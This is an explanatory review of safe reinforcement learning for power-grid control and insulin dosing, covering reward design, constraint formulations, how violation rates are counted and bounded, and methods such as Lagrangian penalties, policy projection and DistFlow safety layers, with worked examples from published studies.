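# Safe reinforcement learning in power grids and medical devices: safety limits, explanation and the evidence from deployment

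## How reinforcement learning would control a grid or a medical device

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher over time. Engineers have proposed RL for electricity grids, where it would set voltages, redirect power or disconnect customers after a fault. Medical researchers have proposed it for insulin pumps, heart devices and brain stimulators. In any of these uses, a bad action can cause harm that later rewards cannot undo, such as a blackout or a coma from low blood sugar. Safe RL, a term researchers first defined in 2015, covers methods that pursue reward while respecting stated safety limits during training, in use, or both.

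Grids and insulin pumps already have automatic controllers, so RL has to improve on them. The full equations for steering an alternating-current network are hard to solve in the time available, and *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all vendors' tools solve a simplified version. Most commercial pumps that adjust their own dose use either a classical feedback rule or a controller with a simple model of the body. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) describes both as robust and easy to interpret, but notes that the feedback rule tends to give too much insulin after meals and that the simple models miss much of how glucose behaves. A neural network can represent a more complicated rule and still compute its answer quickly,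 in less than 20 milliseconds for Diao and colleagues' grid controller.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is what the controller observes at a given moment. The action is what it does next, and the reward is the number it receives afterwards. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, write the aim of training as finding the policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, which in expanded form is:

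J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … ]

R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value in both examples below, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Diao and colleagues built their controller for the high-voltage network around the city of Zhangjiagang in China's Jiangsu province, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines, and 12 generators in five power plants. The state consists of the voltages across the network and the power flowing on each line. Every five minutes the controller chooses a voltage setpoint for each plant, between 0.9 and 1.1 times the nominal value. The reward is negative if a line is overloaded or a voltage is outside its permitted band. If everything is within limits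 and the network loses less power than before, the reward is 50 points plus 10 for each percentage point by which losses fall. If losses rise by 2% or more, the penalty is 100 points. In each training episode the controller makes repeated attempts at a single five-minute snapshot, so the discount applies to successive attempts at one problem and not to hours of operation.

The insulin example has a longer memory. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, gave their controller the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, at five-minute steps. The action is the size of the next dose. The reward is the negative of a clinical risk score, which for a glucose level g in milligrams per decilitre is:

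risk(g) = 10 × [ 3.5506 × ( (ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]²

The score is zero at the best glucose level, near 139, and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280. It penalizes a fall of about 70 from the best level as much as a rise of about 140 because low glucose does damage faster.

Fox and colleagues point out that this reward can favour letting the patient's glucose reach a deadly level. Every step earns zero or less, so the controller can lose the fewest points by ending the episode as soon as possible, and a deadly glucose level ends it early. Having noticed the problem, they added a penalty of 100,000 points for any run in which glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000. That is large enough because, at γ = 0.99, even holding a patient at the edge of that range forever would lose only about 40,000 points.

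### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does not fit

An untrained controller has to try actions to learn what they do. Diao and colleagues' training procedure begins with random voltage setpoints, and rewards stayed negative for roughly the first 150 snapshots. On a live grid, with one snapshot every five minutes, that would mean twelve and a half hours of bad control. The problem is worse for insulin dosing. Emerson and colleagues count 7,000 days of simulated data behind Fox and colleagues' personalised policies and 1,530 days behind a rival method, and they conclude that letting such a learner control a real patient's glucose for years without any safety guarantee would be unethical. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* that training runs to millions of steps, so no expert can watch them all to catch the errors.

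Even if training could be made harmless, the objective would still be an average. Suppose one policy scores one point a day more than another, but on one day in 2,000 it causes a collapse that loses 1,000 points. The collapses lose an average of half a point a day, less than the one point gained, so this policy still scores higher under the formula above. Averages also make a controller look better in testing than it is. Fox and colleagues found that the common practice of training once and reporting a handful of test runs gave unrealistic estimates, because RL with neural networks often has poor worst-case performance. They had to restart training several times, select among the results, and test over thousands of simulated days.

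Ordinary RL also has no way to enforce a limit directly. The designer can only subtract points for a violation, without knowing whether the penalty is the right size. According to Su and colleagues, the policy may ignore the limit if the penalty is too small, and it becomes overcautious and stops exploring if the penalty is too large. They add that it may hover at the limit and occasionally cross it. Designers disagree on how large the penalty should be. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) subtracts 10,000 points for extreme glucose, a tenth of what Fox and colleagues subtract.

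In Diao and colleagues' reward, the penalty for breaking a voltage limit can be smaller than the penalty for a slight rise in losses. Their voltage band runs from 0.97 to 1.07. If voltages enter the formula in those same units, a single node at 1.08 incurs a penalty of about 0.00001 points, while a state with no violation but 1% higher losses incurs 1.5. On these penalties alone, the violation scores better. In practice, the reward also gives 50 points for states with lower losses and no violations, so the flaw matters only when no such state is within reach, which is also when an operator would most want the limit to hold. (The formal definitions of constraints cover how to write a limit that is more than a penalty.) Insulin research has a similar gap. According to *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), most RL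 controllers in the field optimise overall glucose and have no explicit mechanism to stop a high-risk dose.

Emergencies are also hard to learn from because grids are designed to make them rare. Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between early December 2019 and mid-January 2020. That is a respectable data set for ordinary operation, but six weeks of one winter are unlikely to include every kind of storm and equipment failure the region could face. Su and colleagues list extreme weather among the conditions for which historical records are too sparse or unrepresentative for training, and they say safe RL should not be used in such cases.

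### Recorded data and simulators

Offline RL is an alternative to trial and error on the real system that trains only on recorded data. For example, it might search for a better control rule using records from a pump that ran a conventional one.

The difficulty is easiest to see in the update that many RL methods share. They estimate a value Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and revise it as follows:

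Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. The maximum is taken over all possible next actions a′, including doses that appear nowhere in the records. Some of those doses will have estimated values that are too high by error, and the maximum selects them. An online learner would correct the estimate after trying the dose and getting a bad result, but an offline learner has only the records and can't test it. Emerson and colleagues tested three remedies: one keeps the policy to actions like those in the data, another lowers the estimated value of unseen actions, and the third adds a reward for imitating the record. Across 30 virtual patients, offline RL kept glucose in the healthy range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest existing method. It did so without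 more low-glucose events and with less than a tenth of the training data that online RL needed.

That gain is modest but credible, though the "recorded" data came from a simulator. Offline RL removes the danger from training, but the trained policy can still be dangerous in use. Yu and colleagues note that most research on offline RL addresses the mismatch between the data and the real world, not safety limits, and that its algorithms still lack theoretical guarantees.

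Simulators are the other substitute, and diabetes has an unusually good one. The UVA/Padova simulator models digestion, glucose and insulin with differential equations. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020), it was the first computer model that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in place of preclinical trials for certain insulin treatments. Preclinical trials come before human testing, so a simulated result is still not equivalent to a result in patients. Emerson and colleagues add that almost all glucose simulators leave out exercise, stress and illness.

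Grid researchers train on power-flow software of the kind that control rooms use, or on shared benchmarks. *RL2Grid* (2025), designed with grid operators on a simulation framework from the French operator RTE, standardises the tasks and includes the operators' own control rules and safety constraints. Simulation is appealing largely because failures do no harm. In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated test on operating data from the East China Grid, three agents cleared every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases. How far such results apply in practice depends on how closely the model matches the real grid or patient.

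### How much time there is to decide

Whether a person can check an action depends first on the clock, and the settings differ by a factor of a million or so.

| Task | Time for one decision | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay, which isolates a faulty line | Milliseconds | Only beforehand, by fixing the rules |
| Grid emergency control | About 100 to 300 milliseconds | Beforehand, or in a review afterwards |
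| Brain stimulation | A small fraction of a second between pulses | By setting bounds, or switching the device off |
| Insulin dosing | 1 to 15 minutes, often 5 | By announcing meals or overriding the pump |
| Grid dispatch and voltage control | About 5 minutes | By approving or rejecting each action |
| Intensive-care dosing | Hours | By approving each dose |

The two fastest grid figures come from Su and colleagues, who consider safe RL poorly suited to relays and other ultra-fast protection because training cannot cover every fault. The East China and Jiangsu agents responded in under 20 milliseconds, so calculation speed is not the main obstacle for a policy that runs without a separate safety calculation. But sensors and communication links add delay, as does any safety calculation that must run before the action is sent.

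If a grid controller makes a recommendation every five minutes, an operator has time to read it and refuse it. That would fit existing practice. Thayer and Overbye (2020) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* that human operators still did most of the voltage control on transmission networks. An insulin pump also works at five-minute intervals, but it makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of the device. Emerson and colleagues describe a slower controller, which sets a dose every three hours for patients recovering from diabetic ketoacidosis, a crisis that hospitals often treat in intensive care. A doctor could review every dose, but three hours is too long an interval to deal with meals or exercise.

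### Five levels of use, and the word "deployed"

Claims about RL "in practice" cover very different arrangements, and it helps to separate five of them.

1. Simulation on recorded data: researchers take measurements from a real grid or patient and calculate what the controller's actions would have done.
2. Silent running: the controller receives live data and computes actions, but nobody carries them out.
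3. Advisory mode: the controller recommends, and a person or another system decides.
4. Supervised closed loop: the output reaches the equipment or patient without approval of each action, while somebody watches and can stop it.
5. Unsupervised closed loop: the controller acts with nobody watching, inside whatever fixed limits its designers built in.

A controller is deployed, in the ordinary sense, from silent running onwards, when it works on or alongside a real system. Implanted defibrillators have long operated at the top level, delivering shocks without anyone's approval, but they follow preset rules and do not learn. AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026) report in *Closed-Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* that most AI for heart rhythm operates at a much lower level and only issues alerts or risk scores. They argue that closing the loop requires defining when an algorithm may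 act and when it must defer.

Published papers use "deployed" more loosely. The abstract of *XRL-LLM* (2026), a framework for explaining a voltage controller's decisions, describes RL agents as "increasingly deployed" in distribution networks. It then reports that the researchers deployed an agent on an IEEE 33-bus network and cut voltage violations by 90.5%. That network is a standard test case with 33 nodes, which the researchers simulated in a power-flow program called pandapower. Training took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The study does not reach even the first of the five levels because it used no demand measurements, only values drawn at random between half and one and a half times the nominal level. Its introduction calls the work a proof of concept.

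Diao and colleagues also call their software "deployed", with much better reason. It was installed in the Jiangsu control centre in November 2019 and exchanged data with the live energy management system every five minutes. But they describe their tests as numerical simulations in a real-time environment, and a pilot to let the agents switch equipment in a small zone was still under way when they published. They do not report that operators applied the setpoints, so the published results are evidence of silent running, or perhaps advisory mode, but not of closed-loop control.

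## What counts as a violation, and what a violation rate measures

Safe RL can treat a limit as a condition the policy must meet, separate from the reward. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward, the starting conditions and the discount factor. A CMDP adds at least one cost and a limit on that cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes training as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

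"Safe" can still mean different things, because the limit may apply to every step, a total, an average or a probability. The table below shows these forms, adapted from Su and colleagues. The cost c is 1 at a step where the system breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. Σc is the total cost over an episode of T steps. An episode is one run of the controller, such as a day. The designer chooses the allowance ε and the required probability ζ.

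| Constraint | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | c = 0 at every step | No violations at all |
| Discounted cumulative | E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ε | A small expected total, in which later violations count for less |
| Average | E[ Σc / T ] ≤ ε | An expected violation rate per step of at most ε |
| Probabilistic | P[ Σc ≤ ε ] ≥ ζ | With ε = 0, a share ζ of episodes free of violations |

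Many well-known algorithms use the discounted form, which has the same structure as the reward. It is a strange way to protect equipment that runs for years, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, five-minute steps and an allowance of 1, a policy that breaks the limit once, at the first step, uses up the whole allowance. A policy that obeys the limit for 460 steps, about 38 hours, and then breaks it at every step forever also passes, with a discounted cost of 0.98.

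Setting the discount factor to 1 over a fixed episode removes that problem, but the limit still applies to an average, which can hide rare bad episodes just as an average reward can. An expected cost of 1 per episode could mean one bad step in every episode, or 100 bad steps in one episode out of 100.

Wachi and colleagues set out an inequality that connects the two ways of counting:

P(any violation in an episode) ≤ E[number of steps in violation]

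The share of days with at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations per day, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If a controller makes 288 decisions a day and 0.1% of steps are violations, the expected number is 0.288 a day, so at most 28.8% of days contain a violation. The actual share is 25.0% if violations are independent and 0.1% if they always fill an entire day. A designer can cap the daily risk by capping the expected number of violations, but the cap may be far stricter than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that a suitable cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

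Surveys disagree about how hard instantaneous limits are. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes them as significantly harder than cumulative ones, because the policy has to stay safe at every step whatever happens by chance. Wachi and colleagues call them easier to handle, in theory and in practice. The two surveys probably mean different kinds of difficulty. An instantaneous limit is harder to satisfy, but an algorithm can check it one step at a time without keeping a running total.

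### Hard and soft limits

A hard constraint must hold at every step, while a soft constraint is only encouraged by the designer or required to hold on average. Su and colleagues class equipment limits, storage capacities and the balance of power at each node as hard, along with some voltage and stability limits.

Researchers often state a hard limit and then train on a soft one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained a controller to reroute power on simulated grids by changing how lines connect, with a language model suggesting better actions during training. Their problem statement requires voltages and line currents to stay within limits at every time step. They then replace that requirement with a cost based on the share of nodes and lines outside their limits, because a result of "infeasible" alone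 doesn't show the learner how to improve. A controller trained this way learns to keep violations rare, although the problem statement allows none.

A guarantee also depends on when it applies. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that aim for it only once training has converged. An algorithm that is safe only after convergence has to do its learning away from the live grid or the patient. And Su and colleagues warn that even a constraint that holds in theory may fail on a real grid, because the model behind the proof differs from the equipment. (The methods of enforcement come next.)

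The meaning of a violation rate also depends on whether the limit applies to the action or to the resulting state. Limits on actions are easy to enforce because the designer can remove the forbidden actions. An insulin controller with a maximum dose per step will never exceed it. Keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL is much harder, since glucose also depends on food, exercise and the insulin already in the body. Twelve permitted doses in an hour can add up to a dangerous total. Su and colleagues describe finding actions that keep the state safe as the primary challenge in training safe RL for power systems. A report that a controller "never violated its constraints" is therefore weak evidence of safety if the constraints were only on its actions.

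### The usual limits

Grid controllers mostly face limits on voltage, line loading and frequency. The voltage at each bus, a node where lines, generators or customers connect, has to stay near its nominal value. One measure of voltage violation that Su and colleagues cite starts to rise when a bus is more than 5% away from nominal. Line loading has to stay below the rating at which the conductor would overheat. Operators keep frequency within a narrow band around 50 or 60 cycles a second. It falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when the reverse is true.

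According to Su and colleagues, most grid constraints must hold at every instant, though some voltage and line limits can be exceeded briefly. A line limit can allow this, for example, because a conductor takes time to heat up. For such limits, the definition of a violation should include the permitted duration.

Clinical targets for glucose allow some low readings. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) reports an international panel's consensus that most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes should have less than 4% of sensor readings below 70 mg/dL (under an hour a day) and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL (under 15 minutes a day). For older and high-risk patients, the panel allows less than 1% below 70 mg/dL. In pregnancy with type 1 diabetes, when glucose is naturally lower, the limits are less than 4% below 63 mg/dL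 and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

The panel based the type 1 targets partly on what patients could achieve with partly automated insulin pumps, so these allowances don't show that an hour of low glucose is harmless. It acknowledged that no long-term trials had shown how the sensor measures predict clinical outcomes. It also cites an analysis that linked readings below 70 and 54 mg/dL to a greater risk of severe low glucose. Still, a pump that keeps a patient below 54 for 0.9% of the time meets the target, while a grid controller that broke a hard voltage limit for the same share of a year would be in violation for 79 hours.

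An allowance for violations can still be a strict limit. Wachi and colleagues prove that capping the total amount of unsafe behavior in an episode is equivalent to capping it at each step at whatever remains of the allowance. If a controller is allowed an hour a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL and has used 50 minutes by the evening, it has ten minutes left. This daily limit is much stricter than a limit of an hour a day averaged across many patients.

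### How one controller earns several rates

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. A violation rate of 0.1% therefore means about 105 steps in violation each year, or 8.8 hours. The table compares two ways those steps could be distributed.

| Measure | 105 single steps on 105 different days | One unbroken run of 105 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 0.1% | 0.1% |
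| Share of daily episodes | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| Separate violations per 1,000 device-hours | 12 | 0.11 |
| Longest violation | At most about 5 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes |

The scattered violations may be even milder than they look, because a step counts in full however briefly the limit was broken within it. If each excess lasted five seconds, the year's total would be under nine minutes. The single run could be a night-long overload that damages equipment. Measuring only once every five minutes can also undercount violations, because it misses any excess that begins and ends between two measurements.

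For emergency control, violations need to be counted by case, where a case is one fault that the controller had to handle. If a grid has 20 serious faults in a year and the controller fails for one step in two of them, it fails in 10% of cases but in only 0.002% of steps. The rate per step is much lower because it includes the quiet months, which don't test how the controller handles faults.

Zhang and colleagues measure voltage violations in two ways in the same paper. During training they use the share of nodes outside the voltage limits, and in testing they use the share of steps with at least one such node. If one node on a 36-node grid were outside the limits all day, the violation rate would be 2.8% on the training measure and 100% on the testing measure.

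Zhang and colleagues' results also show how a collapse can lower a violation rate. On the 36-bus grid, a controller guided by simple physical rules had the lowest overload rate of the five they compared. It overloaded the grid in 0.451% of steps, against 0.817% for their own method. But it survived an average of only 514 steps before the simulated grid failed, while theirs survived 1,028. Steps after a collapse are never simulated, so they cannot count as overloads. Over 1,028 steps, the rule-guided controller would have about two overloaded steps and 514 steps of blackout. If the blackout steps counted as violations, its rate would be about 50%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its low overload rate came with much shorter survival. The number of steps behind these percentages is uncertain, however, because they give 864 steps as the length of a test on this grid, which does not fit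 an average survival of 1,028.

Combining several rates into a single score makes them harder to check. Zhang and colleagues define a safety cost as 0.9 times the overload rate plus 0.1 times the voltage violation rate. This formula reproduces the published cost for only two of the five controllers when applied to their figures for the 36-bus grid. It gives 0.80 for the rule-guided controller, but the published cost is 0.52. They also swapped the two weights during training.

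Glucose targets also don't measure whether out-of-range readings are clustered. The panel recommends judging a patient on 14 days of data, which is 4,032 readings at five-minute intervals. Forty readings below 54 would be just under 1%, so a patient could spend three hours and 20 minutes below 54 in a single night and still meet the target. Counting episodes helps, but the count depends on how the time out of range is divided. *Glucose dysregulation in hospitalized non-critically ill patients with a suspected infection* counts an episode only when glucose stays out of range for at least 15 minutes. Under that rule, three hours of low glucose could be one long episode, twelve short ones, or none if it came in eighteen ten-minute dips. The study also reports the duration and height of episodes, which removes much of the ambiguity.

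A violation count also ignores how far a reading is past the limit. Readings of 69 and 55 both count once against the 70 limit, although 55 is far more dangerous. The voltage cost that Su and colleagues describe does include size. It is zero within 5% of nominal and then rises with the excess, so a bus at 1.06 times nominal adds 0.01 and a bus at 1.15 adds 0.10. But summing these costs makes ten excesses of 0.01 equal to one of 0.10, so the worst case still needs to be reported separately.

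### What zero observed violations proves

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all faults. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

After 300 fault tests without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1%, because a controller that fails on one fault in a hundred would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a violation. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot establish that.

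The calculation assumes independent tests, and grid tests rarely are. The 300 cases might be 30 fault locations, each at ten levels of demand. If the result at a location hardly changes with demand, the researchers have closer to 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

effective n = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 300 tests are worth about 55, and the bound rises to 5.5%.

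Consecutive steps of live operation are even less independent. A year without a violation has 105,120 steps, which would give a bound of 0.003% if each step were treated as independent. If only 20 serious faults occurred that year, the bound on failures per fault is about 15%. The same problem arises with patients, since thousands of readings from one person are weak evidence of how the controller would treat somebody else.

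The tests also have to resemble the cases that the controller will meet. Random faults from a simulator give no evidence about types of fault that the simulator cannot produce, however many the researchers run. Deliberately severe faults are useful for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them does not predict the rate in an ordinary year. Selecting cases by their results is the most misleading choice. Zhang and colleagues show voltage violations near zero on most days across twelve months, but they took those days from the weeks in which the RL controller performed best, so their comparison cannot show how often it fails in a typical week.

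### What a report has to state

Diabetes researchers have agreed on some of what to report. *Glucose Concentrations of Less Than 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) Should Be Reported* (2017), a joint statement of the American and European diabetes associations, recommends that trials of glucose-lowering drugs report how often glucose falls below 54 mg/dL. Battelino and colleagues also recommend reporting how many days a patient wore the sensor and the percentage of that time it was working, which they say should be at least 70%. At 70%, more than four days of data can be missing from a 14-day period.

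For a learned controller on a grid or in a patient, readers need the following to interpret a violation rate:

- the exact limit, how often the researchers measured it, and any excess or duration that they permitted;
- whether the limit was on actions or on the resulting state;
- the numerator and the denominator as counts, including how they treated missing data and the time after a collapse or an early stop;
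- the number of separate violations, the longest one and the largest excess;
- whether the violations occurred in training or afterwards, and in simulation or on a real system;
- whether the rate describes the policy alone or the policy with a safety layer, a backup controller or a person correcting it;
- how the researchers chose the test cases, how many were independent, and the upper bound that follows, even when the count is zero;
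- the rate of the existing controller on the same cases, in absolute terms. A 90.5% reduction, like the one *XRL-LLM* reports, could take a rate from 10% to 0.95% or from 0.1% to 0.0095%.

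## Ways of keeping a learned controller within its limits

Designers can build a safety limit into training, so that the policy learns to stay within it, or put a separate check, often called a wrapper, between the policy and the equipment. A wrapper can correct a bad action whatever the policy has learned, but it needs some way to predict what the action will do. The table compares the main methods. Its last column counts only the computing needed beyond running the policy.

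| Method | When it acts | What it guarantees at best | What the guarantee depends on | Extra computing in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | Training | The limit holds on average | Training that converges | None |
| Policy projection | Training | The limit holds on average after each update | A good estimate of the policy's expected cost | None |
| Safety layer | Every action | The limit holds at the next step | A model of the action's effect, and at least one safe action | A small optimisation per step |
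| Shield | Every action | No action with a predicted violation gets through | A simulator or model, and a safe substitute | One prediction per action checked |
| Barrier function | Every action | The system never leaves the safe region | The system's dynamics, and strong enough equipment | A small optimisation per step |
| Lyapunov function | Training or every action | The system returns towards its target | A suitable function, which may be hard to find | Usually small |
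| Conservative offline RL | Training | The policy's estimated value is not too high | Records that include good actions | None |

### Training with an adjustable penalty

Ordinary RL subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the penalty during training. If J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and ε the allowance, the policy maximises

L = J_R − λ (J_C − ε)

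The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as the price of a unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The controller runs for a while and records its rewards and costs. One neural network learns to predict future reward and another learns to predict future cost. The policy then shifts towards actions that earn more reward than expected and away from actions that cost more than expected, with λ setting the balance. Finally, λ itself changes. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses this update:

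λ ← λ + α (g − ε), kept between 0 and a maximum

Here g is the measured cost, and α sets how quickly the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The method is easy to add to almost any RL algorithm, and Su and colleagues call it the most common technique in safe RL.

The update depends only on the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit on average and still break it at a given step. Suppose a grid is under strain in 1% of steps. Keeping every line within its rating lowers the policy's reward by 20 points in those steps and by 1 point in all others. At λ = 5, the policy scores best by respecting the limit in ordinary steps and breaking it in strained ones. Its average cost is then 0.01. If the allowance is also 0.01, λ stops changing. Training has converged and the average cost is within the limit, but the controller still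 overloads a line whenever the grid is under strain.

A multiplier above 20 would prevent this, but the algorithm can meet the average limit with a lower one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to using a single multiplier, which applies the same penalty in every state. The alternative is a network that learns a different multiplier for each state.

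The multiplier λ can also oscillate. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian L is linear in λ, so the exact solution for λ is zero when the constraint cost is below the limit and the maximum when it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bang-bang response and replaces it with a smoother one that requires a short numerical search. Updating λ in small steps also reduces the jumps, but the correction comes late, after the policy has spent some time over the limit. Theory guarantees convergence for convex problems, which have no false optima, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

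In practice the method can fail to keep even the average within the limit. *Learning When to Act* describes simulated controllers that balance a pendulum or fly a quadrotor and also choose how long to wait before the next command. A separate test predicts whether a wait would be unsafe. Overriding unsafe choices prevented all violations, by construction. When unsafe choices were only penalised through λ, with an allowance of 0.01, the best saved versions had violation rates of 7.95% for the pendulum and 35.4% for the quadrotor. By the end of training the rates had risen to 43.5% and 59.4%. The final pendulum rate has a standard deviation of 48.6 percentage points, which suggests that some training runs hardly ever broke the limit and others broke it nearly all the time.

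In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) ran a Lagrangian method on four simulated navigation tasks. The method's violation rates per episode were 3.3%, 17.6%, 46.5% and 48.5%. It was a baseline for their new method, and researchers seldom tune baselines as carefully as their own work.

### Projecting the policy

Another family of methods tries to keep the expected cost within its limit after every training update. One of them, projection-based constrained policy optimisation, makes each update in two steps:

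1. Find the new policy with the highest expected reward, among policies close to the current one.
2. If its expected cost exceeds ε, move to the nearest policy whose expected cost does not.

The first step measures how close the new policy is to the current one by how much the probabilities of actions change. Keeping this change small matters because the estimates of reward and cost come from the current policy and become unreliable for a very different one. According to Su and colleagues, these calculations require a lot of computation for large problems and are hard to combine with other kinds of RL.

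Su and colleagues also class projection as a way to satisfy hard constraints at every step, which is fair for methods that project each action, described in the next part. The two steps above project the policy instead, and their constraint is still on an expected cost. In the tests by Hao and colleagues, constrained policy optimisation, the parent method, had violation rates of 50.2% and 46.9% on the same two tasks where the Lagrangian method failed. It did better on a simulated braking problem, stopping the car in time from all 15 starting positions, while the Lagrangian method failed from at least one. However, its cost on that problem averaged 39% above the optimum.

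### Correcting each action

A safety layer corrects the policy's output. Given a proposed action a, it solves

minimise ½ ‖â − a‖² subject to h + g·â ≤ limit

where h is the present value of the limited quantity, g is the predicted change per unit of action, and â is the corrected action. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. With one action and one limit it reduces to simple arithmetic. The layer divides the predicted excess by g and reduces the action by that amount.

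Suppose a bus is at 1.040 per unit, or 4% above its nominal voltage, and the limit is 1.050. The policy proposes to inject 0.8 Mvar of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without delivering net energy. The model predicts a rise of 0.020 per Mvar, so the proposal would bring the voltage to 1.056. Removing the excess of 0.006 requires 0.3 Mvar less, so the layer reduces the injection to 0.5 Mvar. If the true effect is 0.025 per Mvar, the reduced injection still breaks the limit, because the voltage rises to 1.0525. The layer has still helped, since the original proposal would have raised it to 1.060.

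A safety margin can compensate for the error. If the layer uses a limit of 1.048, it allows 0.4 Mvar and the voltage ends at exactly 1.050. But the error grows with the size of the action, so no fixed margin suits every case. From a starting voltage of 1.030, the layer allows 0.9 Mvar with the same margin, and the voltage again ends at 1.0525.

A safety layer also works only if a safe action exists. If the bus voltage is at 1.070 and the equipment can lower it by only 0.010, no available action brings it within the limit, and the designer must decide beforehand what the controller does instead. Su and colleagues add that the quick formula in the original safety-layer method assumes that the system breaks at most one limit at a time, but a stressed grid can easily break several.

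### A safety layer for distribution networks

*DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds its safety layer from the physics of the network and simulates a low-voltage residential network with 18 nodes. At each node, an aggregator controls customers' batteries, solar panels and car chargers, and can raise or lower power by up to 50 kW. The controller chooses these adjustments every 15 minutes and must keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. Its reward is the negative of the total adjustment, which favours intervening as little as possible.

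DistFlow is a set of equations for power flow in distribution networks. Without its small term for line losses, the square of each voltage becomes a linear function of the power at the nodes. In simplified notation:

v² ≈ v₀² + 2 (R p + X q)

Here v₀ is the voltage at the substation, p and q are the active and reactive power that the nodes inject, and R and X come from the resistance and reactance of the lines. Each training step then runs as follows:

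1. The policy proposes adjustments, with random noise added so that it explores.
2. The layer predicts the voltages. If any would be outside the limits, it solves for the nearest adjustments that keep them all inside, with a small margin.
3. The simulator applies the result and returns the reward and the new state.
4. The algorithm stores the corrected action and learns from it, in place of the original proposal.

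The researchers tested the trained controllers on 30 days not in the training data. The gap in the table is how far each controller's use of power adjustments was from an optimum calculated with a perfect forecast.

| Controller | Average violations in a 96-step day | Gap to the optimum | Computing time for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the DistFlow layer | 0 | 11.6% | 29.0 s |
| PPO with a penalty | 12 | 44.3% | 15.4 s |
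| TD3 with a penalty | 14 | 35.9% | 15.7 s |
| DDPG with a penalty | 15 | 37.2% | 15.7 s |
| DDPG with a learned safety layer | 19 | 67.1% | 25.0 s |
| SAC with a penalty | 23 | 56.1% | 16.0 s |

TD3, PPO, DDPG and SAC are standard RL algorithms. With the layer, each decision took about 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough when decisions are 15 minutes apart but would be slow for emergency control.

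The learned safety layer used a model trained on data collected by a random policy, and the model fitted the network poorly. DDPG with this layer had no fewer violations than DDPG with a plain penalty, and a much larger gap to the optimum. Hou and colleagues explain that the poor model pushed actions in the wrong direction, which spoiled the data the policy learned from.

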